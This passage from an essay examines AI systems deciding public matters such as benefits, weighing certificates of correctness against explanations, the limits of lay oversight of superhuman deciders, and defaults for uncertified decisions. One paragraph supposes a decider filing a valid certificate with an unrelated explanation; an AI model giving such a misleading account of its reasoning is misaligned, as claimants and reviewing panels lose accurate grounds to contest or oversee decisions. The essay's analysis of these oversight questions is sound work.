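With these safeguards, a decider can't choose a timetable to hurt someone. It may still be able to decide which streets need repairs and when to start, so the rule would have to cover those questions too. The people who write the rule can also abuse it. For example, a rule that starts with the streets whose residents have complained most may send the diggers to the mayor's critics first, even though it sounds neutral. Courts would still need to apply the doctrine of improper purpose to the rule itself, but they would be judging one public rule and the people who wrote it instead of thousands of separate choices by a machine.

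### Proof without reasons

Suppose the benefits office uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it applied an approved but secret rule to the woman's true earnings and medical record. She can be certain the office made no mistake, but she still doesn't know why she lost her payments, or whether she would lose them again if she worked two hours less.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that this would wrong her. People depend on institutions whose rules they did not write, so they have a strong interest in what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests to those who decide about them and to pursue those interests within the system. To do this, they need to know the rules in advance, so they can plan, and how a decision was made, so they can seek a remedy. A proof that the office followed a secret rule does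 not help them much with either.

Theories of public reason also require legitimacy. According to John Rawls, the state may use its power over citizens only on a basis that they can all reasonably be expected to accept, so a correct decision is not enough if the state cannot offer an acceptable reason for it. That reason might justify a general rule, however, and leave the individual case to a proof. If parliament has publicly defended an earnings limit, the state seems to owe a refused claimant only the payroll entry that shows earnings above the limit. But if an AI system designed the rule and nobody can explain why it is fair, the state again lacks an acceptable reason.

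One reply is that people mainly need decisions to be right. The ethicist Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine often works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, relying on evidence that it worked. Fluent explanations can also lead people to accept wrong answers. On this view, a tribunal that reliably catches errors gives the claimant most of what an explanation was supposed to provide.

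London's argument is convincing for questions like whether a scan shows a tumour, where there is a correct answer and the patient shares the doctor's aim. It is weaker for decisions about benefits, because a claimant may accept that the office followed its rule but want to argue that the rule is unfair, which she can't do without knowing the rule. Mathematicians also value understanding separately from proof. They believe that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct but have so far learned very little from it, as NPR reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

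If a tribunal required both a proof and reasons, the decider might file a valid certificate with a pleasant but unrelated explanation, a danger illustrated by the mismatch between Lean code and written papers. The panel would check the certificate, and the claimant would read the explanation. Brandes notes that Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A certificate alone would not satisfy that duty, and an explanation that did might still be impossible to check. The safest arrangement is for the reasons to be the steps of the certificate, which works for an earnings limit but rarely for a complicated plan.

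The view that reliable checking suffices also assumes that somebody has good grounds to call the checking reliable. The panel has to rely on its judgment of experts or the AI system itself for whatever a certificate leaves open, such as whether the specification is sensible. The legal scholar Scott Brewer argued in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) that when two scientists disagree in court, a judge or juror without scientific training usually has to choose between them by credentials or manner, which makes the verdict arbitrary even if it happens to be right. He proposed that whoever has the legal authority to decide should also have the scientific competence, but human reviewers can't meet that requirement when the decider is superhuman.

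The philosopher Alvin Goldman was more hopeful in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their competence, signs of bias, and their track records. Most of these lose value here. An AI system can easily argue persuasively whether or not it is right. Agreement counts only if the other experts would have disagreed had the claim been false, so ten copies of a decider that is right 95% of the time give no more assurance than one. The panel can look into bias by asking who supplied the system and what the supplier gains.

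Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. A layperson cannot calculate the date of an eclipse, but she can see on the day whether the astronomer was right. Certificates offer a similar benefit without the wait, because they turn a claim that only an expert could judge into one that anybody can test. Where no such test exists, the panel has to rely on track records, despite their weakness on rare decisions.

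### When there is no certificate

Mathematicians can leave an unproved claim open. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists mathematically, but is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it. Nobody has to act on the claim in the meantime. But a benefits office must either pay a claimant next month or not, so the law needs a default for decisions without a certificate.

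The law could treat a decision without a certificate as void, refer it to people, or presume it valid. In the earlier example of 1,000 appeals against stopped payments, 335 decisions have no certificate, and 50 of those are wrong. The table separates the two kinds of error, again assuming that a panel errs in 10% of cases.

| Default for uncertified decisions | Wrong decisions left in place | Correct decisions reversed |
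|---|---|---|
| Void | 0 | 285 |
| Referred to a panel | 5 | about 29 |
| Presumed valid | 50 | 0 |

The best default depends on how bad the two errors are relative to each other. With these figures, voiding every uncertified decision is better than referral only if wrongly stopping a payment is at least 51 times as bad as wrongly continuing one. Presuming validity is better than referral only if wrongly stopping a payment is less than about two thirds as bad as wrongly continuing one. Referral is best in the wide range between those ratios, but it requires 335 hearings that the other two defaults do not.

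Referral needs a second default for the months before the hearing. Suppose hearings take six months to arrange and the payment is £400 a month. If payments continue, the state spends £684,000 on the 285 people who are not entitled to them. If payments stop, 50 people go without a total of £120,000 they are owed. The second sum is smaller, but some of those 50 may lose their homes while they wait.

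The effect of voiding a decision depends on what the decision was. If the office has stopped a payment, voiding the decision restores it. If the office has refused a new application, the applicant still gets nothing until someone makes a new decision. If an inspector has closed a dangerous restaurant, voiding the closure reopens it and puts its customers at risk. A single default for all government decisions would therefore protect some people while putting others at risk.

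Presuming validity costs the state the least, but it gives the decider no reason to produce certificates and is dangerous when the person affected can't inspect the system. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 local post office operators were convicted in cases that relied on apparent shortfalls reported by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, which had serious faults. Few of them could get the evidence to challenge it. Robodebt likewise left welfare recipients to disprove an averaged income, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

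A stricter default for uncertified decisions gives governments more reason to make only decisions they can prove correct. Suppose a council runs a benefit with a fixed formula and a hardship fund for unusual cases. It can certify 95% of its correct refusals under the formula but only 20% under the fund. If uncertified refusals are void, most people who appeal against a refusal from the fund will get money, whether or not they are in hardship. The fund soon overspends, so the council closes it and moves its budget to the formula benefit. Nobody has decided that people with unusual problems matter less, but they lose their help.

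Michael Power described a similar effect in *The Audit Society* (1997), arguing that audited organisations reshape their work to make it easier to audit. Some of that would be welcome, because rules that a program can certify are usually clear and public, which helps people plan, as Vredenburgh wants. But a housing officer who visits a tenant may see that she is frightened of her neighbour. Her fear is not an input to any formula, and a strict default would lead the office to stop such visits.

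Referral relies less on the rules, as long as the office keeps enough people who can decide the remaining cases well. As deciders certify more decisions, those people will see fewer ordinary cases and get less practice. If their error rate rose from 10% to 15%, referral would produce about as many errors as presuming every decision valid.
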